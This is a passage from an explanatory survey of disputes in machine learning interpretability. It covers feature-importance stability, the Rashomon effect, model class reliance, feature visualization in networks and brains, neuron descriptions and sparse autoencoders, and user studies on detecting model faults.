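Every figure is exact, so no experiment could show which row is right. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. A surveyor deciding whether to keep counting rooms as well as measuring the floor needs the total Sobol index. That index would mislead an economist asking which measurements carry information about prices, because rooms and floor area could both score close to zero.

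## Second dispute: whether one model's ranking can be trusted

Two analysts can train equally accurate models on the same loans and get different feature rankings. They can't use accuracy to decide which ranking better describes what predicts default in general. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who ignore the effect can draw conflicting conclusions from identical data.

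Good models can rank the same features differently, partly because a model can rely on any of several correlated features. The training sample, the model's settings and the random numbers used in training also affect the ranking. Researchers disagree about whether to report how much the rankings vary between good models, combine the models before explaining them, or explain only the model in use.

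### How much rankings change

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured the problem on 13 data sets for classification and 13 for regression, including data on spam emails, frog calls and bicycle rentals. They ranked features by the coefficients of linear models, the impurity importances of trees and forests, permutation importance, Shapley values and several attribution methods for neural networks. For each data set, they drew 100 random training sets of 70% of the cases and compared the resulting rankings.

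Their main measure was average overlap, which compares the top of two rankings at every depth down to k:

average overlap = (1/k) × Σ over depths d from 1 to k of (number of features in both top-d lists) / d

The table shows the calculation for k = 3.

| Depth | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Features in both lists so far | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income | loan size | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 2 | loan size | income | 2 of 2 | 1 |
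| 3 | age | postcode | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Average | | | | 0.56 |

If the second ranking had put the same three features in the order income, postcode, loan size, the average would have been 0.72, because a feature that both rankings place first counts as shared at every depth.

In Gan and colleagues' main results, which use the top ten features, two classification methods applied to the same training set usually had an overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3. Two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a penalised logistic regression, predicted the same class for 92% of test cases on average, but their rankings had an overlap of 0.34. These figures aren't directly comparable, because classifiers often agree by chance. Even so, an analyst using one model and an analyst using the other would make nearly the same predictions but report quite different features.

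A single method's stability also varied between data sets. The logistic regression's rankings had an average overlap of 0.81 on gene activity in tumours but only 0.22 on DNase sequencing data, which show where DNA is accessible to proteins. On the DNase data, permutation scores from a random forest had an overlap above 0.9, while every other method had an overlap below 0.3.

The forest's impurity scores were among those below 0.3, so the high figure may not mean that the forests were stable. Tied scores are one possible explanation. With thousands of redundant features, shuffling any one of them may change no predictions, which would leave most scores at exactly zero. Software that breaks ties by column order would then put many of the same features in the top ten every time.

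The overlap between rankings also depends on the number of features. Two random orderings of p features have an expected top-ten overlap of 5.5/p, which is 0.42 for the 13 features in the wine data and 0.0004 for the 13,244 in the tumour data. This may partly explain why rankings seemed more stable in regression, where several data sets had few features.

Gan and colleagues found no reliable link between accuracy and stability, so an accurate model can still have an unstable ranking. Within a data set, more accurate models did not generally have more stable rankings, with two exceptions among the 13 data sets in each task. Across data sets, the relationship was not significant for any method after correcting for multiple tests. In regression, though, the fitted line for every method appeared to slope upwards, and 13 data sets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

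On average, rankings were most stable for forests and least stable for Shapley values and neural networks. The classification networks made only two passes through the training data, so unfinished training may account for some of their instability. The study could also understate the instability of every method, because any two of its training sets shared about 70% of their cases. Rankings from independent samples would probably differ more.

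The study covers only tabular data, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. An alphabetical list of features, for example, would overlap perfectly every time. Gan and colleagues found a less artificial example when they tested clustering algorithms on data from nine species of bee. One algorithm produced almost identical groups from different subsets, with a similarity of 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance gives 0. But its groups scored only 0.47 when compared with the actual species.

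### The range among good models

Fisher and colleagues address the disagreement by studying every good model in a chosen class, such as all linear models. They call a model near-optimal if its expected loss is at most a small amount, ε, above that of a reference model. For each near-optimal model, they calculate model reliance, the loss after scrambling a feature divided by the original loss. Model class reliance is the range of these values:

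[lowest reliance, highest reliance] among models with loss ≤ reference loss + ε

Suppose a lender records income twice, once from payslips and once from bank statements. Both columns have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The outcome is the average of the two plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and the lender considers only linear models.

| Model uses | Squared error | Reliance on payslip income | Reliance on bank-statement income |
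|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips only | 1.005 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| Both equally | 1.000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Bank statements only | 1.005 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

The range for each column is about 1.00 to 2.98 when the best model is the reference and ε is 0.005. This range shows that an almost equally good model relies completely on bank statements, though an analyst with only the first model might conclude that they are useless.

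The same measure works for groups of features. If the lender scrambles both columns together, every near-optimal model has a reliance between 2.84 and 3.12, so all of them rely on some record of income. Fisher and colleagues also propose a version based on conditional importance. Its range here is 1.00 to 1.02, because neither column adds much information beyond the other.

A low upper limit means that an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whichever good model she chooses. If the lower limit is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. Both limits depend on the class and on ε, so an analyst could widen the range by tolerating worse models. The limits are also hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues give methods for linear models and kernel regressions, a flexible kind of model that compares each case with a set of reference cases, but describe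 neural networks as an open problem.

Their study of COMPAS, the proprietary score of reoffending risk, used records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained kernel regressions to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not reoffending itself, and set ε to about 10% of the loss.

| | Race and sex | Age, number of prior offences and whether the charge is a felony |
|---|---|---|
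| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range among near-optimal models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raised the reference model's loss by 9%, but could raise a near-optimal model's loss by as much as 56%. The ranges for the two groups of features do not overlap, although their confidence intervals overlap slightly. These results support Fisher and colleagues' conclusion that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score.

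Applying the range to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some near-optimal model relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS relies on that group or its unmeasured proxies. Nobody outside the company can check this. Race and sex can also still have indirect effects on a model that relies little on them. If the police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the number of prior offences will carry information about race, but this analysis groups that number with the features other than race and sex.

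### A distribution instead of a range

The range can change with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one simulated data set of 124 cases. The number of near-optimal models varied from ten to more than ten thousand. On a score where zero means no importance, one feature's range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a good model can do without the feature, and the second that every good model needs it.

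A range also doesn't show whether most models lie near the top, the bottom or the middle, so Donnelly and colleagues calculate a distribution.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find all its near-optimal models.
2. Calculate the feature's importance in each model.
3. For any value k, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most k.
4. Repeat for many bootstrap samples and average the shares.

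Suppose one sample has ten near-optimal models, four of which give postcode an importance of at most 0.1. Another sample has 10,000, of which 1,000 do. The shares are 0.4 and 0.1, so their average is 0.25. Pooling all the models would give a share of 0.10, because almost all of them come from the second sample.

These shares depend on how many models of each kind the class contains, so they are not probabilities that a feature matters. If the class includes many slight variations on one tree, each of them counts. Donnelly and colleagues connect the distribution to the process behind the data by assuming that models whose losses closely match those of the true process will also have similar importances. This assumption is harder to defend when features are near-duplicates. In the lender's example, two models with the same error have reliances of 1.00 and 2.98 on payslip income.

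The method works with most importance scores, but only for model classes whose near-optimal models a computer can find. In 2023, small decision trees were the only nonlinear class for which public software could list all of these models. Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to human T cells and found that the gene LINC00486 was important for predicting HIV load. Earlier work had not linked this gene to HIV, so the finding still needs to be tested in the laboratory.

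### Averaging the models first

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the predictions of several models and then calculating feature importance for the combined model. It argues that averaging importance scores is usually the wrong way to combine models.

Suppose the best possible prediction for a borrower is a 10% risk, and two models predict 5% and 15%. Each has an excess squared error of 0.0025, so their average excess error is also 0.0025. Averaging the predictions gives 10%, which has no excess error. In general, if the loss is convex, as squared error is, the loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the models' losses.

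This matters for LOCO, the rise in loss when a model is retrained without a feature, because any difference between the two models' excess errors distorts the score. Averaging the scores of many models reduces the noise from limited test data but leaves the excess errors in place. Under squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive the approximation

error after averaging the models ≈ [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B] × error after averaging the scores

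where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their predictions. With ten models, the error falls by 45% if ρ is 0.5, but by only 9% if ρ is 0.9. The derivation also requires the models' systematic errors, which averaging cannot reduce, to be the same with and without the feature.

Paillard and colleagues tested the argument on three simulated problems with 20 features, using forests and neural networks and repeating each test 100 times. For LOCO and SAGE, averaging the models before computing importance generally gave more accurate scores and better separated useful features from useless ones. The gain was larger when the models came from different bootstrap samples than when they differed only in their random numbers. Averaging the scores instead sometimes reduced their variance more, but the remaining bias made the total error larger. Rankings from the averaged models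 also agreed better across different parts of the data.

Paillard and colleagues ran a test on real data from 572 breast cancer patients, using 50 genes, ten of which earlier research had linked to the cancer's subtypes. They shuffled the values of the other 40 genes across patients so that the right answer was known. Averaging the models before ranking the genes with LOCO put more of the ten near the top. But the shuffling also removed any correlation between the useless genes and the useful ones, which made the task easier than usual.

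They then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted-tree models combined by averaging explained 62% of the variance, compared with a mean of 54% for the individual models. Leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, had a high LOCO score both in the combined model and when the individual models' scores were averaged. Two proteins related to insulin and body fat also had clear scores in the combined model, but the error bars on their averaged scores largely overlapped zero. The true importances are unknown here, and the ten models had widely varying settings, which probably made some of them poor and favoured combining them.

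The benefit of averaging models before explaining them, rather than averaging their explanations, depends on the importance score. Paillard and colleagues found little improvement for permutation and conditional importance. Both scores use the same model before and after changing a feature, so the excess error largely cancels. There is no benefit for Integrated Gradients, because the attribution for an average of models exactly equals the average of their attributions.

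Someone estimating LOCO or SAGE for a population therefore has good reason to average the models first. But a single score from the combined model would hide the disagreement between models that Fisher's and Donnelly's groups want to expose. In the lender's example, averaging the payslip model with the bank-statement model gives each column a reliance of 1.50, a value that neither original model has for either column.

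### The model in use

The choice of ranking is simpler for an auditor, who should explain whatever the lender has deployed. If that is the model that uses only payslips, its reliance of 2.98 on payslip income is the relevant figure. A fault in the payslip records could nearly triple the loss, and the existence of an equally good model based on bank statements would not protect any applicant. If the lender deploys an average of ten models, the auditor should explain that average.

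Much of the instability that Gan and colleagues measured comes from retraining, which is no reason to distrust a ranking for one fixed model. But the auditor has to repeat the audit whenever the lender retrains, since the new model may use different features even if it is just as accurate as the old one.

Other accurate models can still matter to an auditor who objects to a variable the deployed model uses. If the range of reliance on postcode starts at 1.00, the lender could choose a model that predicts almost as well without relying on postcode, so it would need a reason other than accuracy to keep its current model.

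## Third dispute: whether pictures of neurons show what neurons do

Researchers can disagree about what a picture of a network's unit means. A synthesised image shows what activates the unit most strongly, but ordinary inputs rarely activate it that much, and the unit may respond to other things in them.

Suppose two units both reach an activation of 10 on the same synthesised image of a dog's face. On ordinary photographs, one unit responds only to dogs, while the other also reaches 6 whenever a car appears. A researcher who maximised each unit's activation could get the same picture for both. If the photographs contain many more cars than dogs, most of the second unit's activity will come from cars.

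The dispute is about whether the image helps a person predict how the unit responds to the inputs the network normally receives. Nobody disputes that the image activates the unit, since anyone can check by running it through the network.

### Asking people to predict activations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied that question experimentally in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception V1, an image classifier that researchers have often studied with synthesised images. Each trial concerned one channel of the network.

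1. The participant sees reference images on either side of the screen. Those on one side activate the channel strongly, and those on the other side activate it weakly.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One activates the channel strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant picks the photograph that seems more likely to activate the channel, and rates their confidence.
4. The software reveals the answer.

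The reference images were either synthesised or ordinary photographs. In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Participants who saw no reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthesised images.

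A further experiment with 23 participants produced the same pattern. Experts on these networks did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, their accuracy was 65% if it was synthesised and 73% if it was a photograph.

Synthesised images therefore contain information about a channel, but researchers who have the dataset can learn more from the photographs that activate it most. The comparison favours photographs somewhat, because participants had to choose between photographs. The reference photographs and the correct answer may share a background, so a participant can match them without knowing what the channel responds to. Borowski and colleagues tested participants on photographs because people need to understand a model's decisions about natural inputs.

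In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on nine networks to find out whether larger ones are easier to understand. Larger networks might be easier because having more units reduces the need to use one unit for several concepts. The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people online and tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network, with 30 people judging each unit.

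The networks ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1) to 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Synthesised images helped less than photographs in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tried both. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthesised images more useful, but still less useful than photographs.

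The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, which uses the photographs with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell nearly to chance when they were synthesised. Yet a response at the 99th percentile is still unusually strong, since only about 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs exceed it. This is the critics' best evidence, because people who could recognise a unit's strongest inputs often failed to recognise others that still activated it strongly.

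The harder task would be unfair if the less extreme photographs produced a separate cluster of weaker responses with a different cause. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a cluster and found that the activations tapered off smoothly. That doesn't fully rule out a different cause, since a unit could respond strongly to dogs and less strongly to cars without leaving a gap between the two sets of activations.

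Their claim about scale also rests on a limited range of network sizes. The largest network had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and was tiny by current standards. The usual settings for synthesising images come from work on GoogLeNet and may put other networks at a disadvantage, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important ones for each network.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), they replaced the participants with a network that imitates human judgements of visual similarity. It picks whichever photograph looks more like the strongly activating references and less like the weakly activating ones. Its scores agreed well with the human ones, so they applied it to more than 70 million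 units in 835 models. Units in more accurate models tended to be less interpretable.

This substitute only compares appearances and gets similar scores to people, so a high score on the human test may require no more than matching pictures that look alike.

### Following an image through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined activity inside the network instead of asking people. If a synthesised image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

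They tested this on the final layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class. For every earlier layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for a photograph paired with the synthesised image for its class. They then put the results on a common scale:

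score = (synthesised and real − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

Each term is an average correlation. A score of 1 means the network processes a synthesised cat as if it were another photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means the synthesised cat is no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of an aeroplane is. If the correlations in a layer were 0.50 within a class, 0.30 between classes and 0.32 for synthesised images, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10.

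Through the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to zero. They rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference is normal in the earliest layers, because synthesised images have unusual colours and textures. But they argue that the similarity should appear by the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these images do not explain how networks process natural images.

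The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the correlation includes every unit in a layer, even those that have no influence on the cat unit. A synthesised image might activate the few units that matter for cats but omit everything else a photograph contains, and so score low despite being a good explanation. A more direct test would compare only the activations that contribute to the cat unit's output. A high score wouldn't prove that a picture is reliable, and Geirhos and colleagues present their check as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

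They still consider synthesised images useful for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and recommend using the images alongside examples from the dataset. Someone who controls a network can also make these images unrelated to its normal behaviour, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

### What the maximum can guarantee

Better image synthesis would not fully solve the problem, because Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee reliable predictions about a network's units if it supplies only the extremes of their activation.

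They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation would supply the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activation values. The question is how well a person who knows these facts can predict f(x) for a new image x.

One guess is always fairly safe. The point halfway between the highest and lowest activations can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other way of using the four facts has a better worst case. For any unit f and any prediction rule, there is another unit f′ with the same four facts for which

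largest error over all images ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

This holds even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that the network was trained in the usual way to reduce its loss. A related theorem shows that the four facts cannot guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two simple units show why. Each takes a two-pixel image and returns a weighted sum of the pixels. One weights the left pixel 0.9 and the right pixel 0.1, and the other reverses the weights.

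| Left pixel | Right pixel | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have their maximum when both pixels are white and their minimum when both are black, so their pictures are identical. When only the left pixel is white, Unit 1 is near its maximum and Unit 2 near its minimum.

With a single pixel, the problem disappears, because two points determine a straight line. Of the kinds of function on Geirhos and colleagues' list, only constant functions and straight-line functions of one input can always be predicted exactly from the four facts. A person who knows that the unit's activation changes slowly enough from one image to another can at least use the facts to tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

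The theorem is about the worst case, and a method without a guarantee can still work for most photographs. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, perhaps because real units tend to respond to things people recognise. The theorem also assumes the person sees only images with extreme activations, so it doesn't rule out a display that adds images with moderate activations.

### Pictures from models of the brain

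Neuroscientists apply the same technique to networks that predict brain activity. They can then show the synthesised image to the subject and measure the brain's response, which tests the image independently of the model that produced it. Several studies skip this step, so their results are about the models rather than the brain.

In *The DeepTune framework for modeling and characterizing neurons in visual cortex*, Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied 71 neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, using recordings from macaques shown thousands of photographs. Different models can produce different pictures for the same neuron, so the researchers built 18 models of each, one for every combination of three image classifiers, three layers from each classifier and two kinds of regression. To make a consensus image, they combined the gradients from all 18 models, keeping what was consistent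 across models and discounting the rest.

For one neuron, images from four of the models all showed a curve bending about 90 degrees. One of them also had fine detail that the others lacked, and Abbasi-Asl and colleagues treated this detail as noise.

A consensus is more trustworthy than a picture from one arbitrary model, but all 18 models used classifiers trained on ImageNet and may share their faults. One model of typical accuracy captured only about 30% of the variation in firing that the images could explain. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues describe their pictures as ready to test on the neurons, but they had not yet done so.

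Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, also worked entirely with a model. TRIBE v2, from Meta, predicts the results of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. Bladon and Bent synthesised images for seven visual regions and compared them with what neuroscientists already know. The images for the earliest area contained small edges, and those for later areas had larger and more organised shapes. Images for a region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for a region that responds to motion contained streaks, even though the images were still. Images for the region that responds to places contained only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret further.

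The agreement suggests that the model has learned some real features of the brain's organisation. However, the people judging the pictures knew which region each picture was for. Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five face-region pictures in their main display with the clearest face they had produced, so the display makes the method look a little better than it is.

In their measurements, the face region's predicted activation was 0.339 for its synthesised image, 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a drawing of one. They tried only one photograph and one drawing, but the synthesised image scored about four times as high as the photograph, so something besides its resemblance to a face probably contributes to the activation. Bladon and Bent reach much the same conclusion, and they found that the most face-like picture did not have the highest activation.

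A picture of what most excites a neuron also leaves out whatever suppresses it. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, and trained models to predict their responses. Many of the neurons fire at a moderate rate when the screen is blank. One visual feature raises that rate and a different one lowers it. For a V4 neuron, these features might be two textures or two arrangements of curves.

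Karantzas and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through their models to find the ones that activated each neuron most and least. A neuron's least activating photographs resembled one another about as much as its most activating ones did, so its lowest responses were to a particular kind of image rather than to anything it wasn't tuned to. They then used each image's similarity to the two extremes to predict each V4 neuron's modelled response to about 200,000 images. For neurons with this two-sided behaviour, the predictions explained an average of 23% of the variance. Replacing either extreme with random images made the predictions worse.

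Recordings from the monkeys supported part of this account. Among the photographs the monkeys had seen, the one with the lowest predicted response tended to push these neurons below their resting rate. For the synthesised images, Karantzas and colleagues relied on other models they had trained independently.

### Pictures shown to brains

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the responses of thousands of mouse neurons to 5,100 photographs, trained a network to predict those responses, synthesised new images and tested these on the same neurons. According to Karantzas and colleagues, earlier studies in mice and macaques have confirmed that images synthesised to excite a neuron reliably produce strong responses.

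Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, tried this in people. They used scans of people watching two hours of film clips to learn how an image classifier's activations relate to the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. They then summed the predicted responses in each of five regions, synthesised images to maximise the totals, and showed those images to people in a scanner.

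Shinkle and Lescroart report detailed results for two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Chance alone would be expected to produce less than one significant result in the ten comparisons. Shinkle and Lescroart also made images from the scans of four people, showed the images to four other people, and found significant differences in three of the five regions.

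These comparisons were between synthesised images, so they don't show whether a photograph would have worked as well. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) included photographs. A face-responsive region and a body-responsive region were both more active for the best synthesised images than for the best photographs. Images predicted to produce the highest responses also had more effect than those predicted to produce average ones, and the difference was larger where the model was more accurate.

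The brain experiments are good evidence that a synthesised image can reflect a neuron's real preference and not just a quirk of the model. This matters in neuroscience because nobody can calculate a neuron's response to a new image. In an artificial network, the researcher already knows that the image activates the unit, so the same result would add nothing. The experiments therefore don't resolve the objection based on Zimmermann's harder task, that knowing what excites a unit most is little help in predicting its weaker responses.

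### Scoring written descriptions

Researchers usually interpret a neuron in a language model by looking at the texts that activate it most, but the choice of dataset can change what the neuron seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early Google language model, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's top sentences could suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a different one in another.

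Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for recipes, 4 for contracts and at most 1 for anything else. Its top texts would all be recipes in a collection of web pages and all contracts in a collection of legal documents. A description based on either collection would look convincing but miss half of what the unit responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion partly to each dataset covering only a small part of the range of possible sentences, and they advise testing a description on several datasets.

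OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic way to score descriptions.

1. GPT-4 reads some texts, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then reads other texts and uses only the description to predict the activation at each token.
3. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

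OpenAI applied this to all 307,200 neurons in the feedforward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. The score depends on which texts the test includes. The description "recipes" would score well for the unit above if the test contained recipes and ordinary web pages, but badly if it also contained contracts.

A description can also predict when a neuron is active without describing what the neuron does. Testing what it does requires changing its activation and observing the effect on the model's output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether each neuron was active for all the texts that fitted OpenAI's description of it and for no others, and whether changing its activation altered how the model handled the described concept. Even the descriptions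 with the highest scores had high error rates, and changing the activations had little or no effect of the expected kind.

Intervention can also reveal a meaning that isn't apparent from the top texts. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues strengthened a direction in a model and scored descriptions of it by how well they explained the resulting change in output. Some directions that the usual scores had marked as uninterpretable could be interpreted this way.

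### Checks on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn directions that are often easier to describe than single neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ease of description is evidence about what a model has learned. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, so their directions should be hard to describe if ease of description reflects learning. They report that automatic scores were similar for random and trained models.

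One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever the text contains "Tuesday", and a description of that direction will predict its activations very well, even though the pattern comes from the text. A high score is therefore more informative when the same procedure scores much lower on a random model.

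The directions also depend on the random numbers used to start training the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and changed only these starting numbers. With about 131,000 directions in each autoencoder, only about 30% appeared in both. The rest aren't necessarily wrong. One autoencoder might have a single direction for dogs where another has separate directions for terriers and spaniels, and both could rebuild the activations well. But an analyst who treats either set as the list of concepts the model uses will get a different list after training again with different starting numbers.

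*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in artificial data built from known directions, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true directions. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained some autoencoders normally and others with some of their parts, such as the directions, fixed at random values. The normal ones had an average interpretability score of 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87. The two kinds also worked about equally well for editing the model's behaviour, so even a successful edit may not show that training found the right directions.

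## Fourth dispute: whether these summaries help people find a model's faults

A summary of a model can be accurate without helping anyone notice that the model is wrong. Suppose a clerk entered an age of 38 for borrowers whose real age was missing, and most of those borrowers repaid. A plot of the lender's model would correctly show a sharp dip in predicted risk at 38. One analyst might recognise a data error, while another might conclude that 38-year-olds are unusually careful with money.

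Supporters of these tools can point to published cases in which an explanation exposed a fault. Sceptics point to experiments in which people given similar explanations missed faults that the researchers had planted.

### Data scientists and importance plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted this kind of error and several others in American census records from 1994. They then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to explain boosted trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so can be read without a separate explanation. All 11 were given a tutorial, along with plots for the whole dataset and for single predictions, and answered questions designed to bring out six problems.

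| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| An age of 38 replaced the real one for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employment appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The data might be too old for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

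Participants noticed the first four problems, which were in the data, only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Most spotted that the data were old, but that was fairly clear without a plot. Participants were also confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One decided that the spike at 38 "makes sense" despite being unable to explain it.

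Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the whole survey, 68% rated the model's readiness above neutral. Only 2% could accurately describe what the score in the dataset-level plot measured. People with more experience, and those who read the plots more accurately, tended to be less willing to deploy the model.

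The study found that having a plot often made people comfortable with a model they should have questioned. It had no group that worked without a tool, so it cannot show whether the plots were better or worse than just looking at the data.

### Shortcuts that users did not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included the missing comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same tag, pattern or blur to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

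They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants saw heatmaps, rankings of the most influential training images, concept scores, or only the model's predictions. The concept scores came from a method called TCAV, which measures how much the predictions for a class depend on a concept that the user defines with example images.

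Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

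Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning, because the median rating never fell below neutral. This seems to slightly understate the effect of heatmaps and concept scores. Without a warning, people who saw them gave the faulty model a neutral 3 and the normal one a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a neutral rating would not stop many deployments. People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept scores.

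Heatmaps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the dog-breed model that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for a model that ignored it. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would have learned little about whether the model used it. None of these methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

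*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown signals. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations of models with and without the fault, but an engineer checking a new model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

Later studies have also made practical claims without testing them with users. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech recordings so that an emotion classifier learned to rely on them. Its explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the paper concludes that they would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. Adebayo's results give reason to doubt this. The explanation for the normal model also gave the cough some importance, so a developer would have to judge how much importance indicated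 a problem.

### Hypotheses from slices

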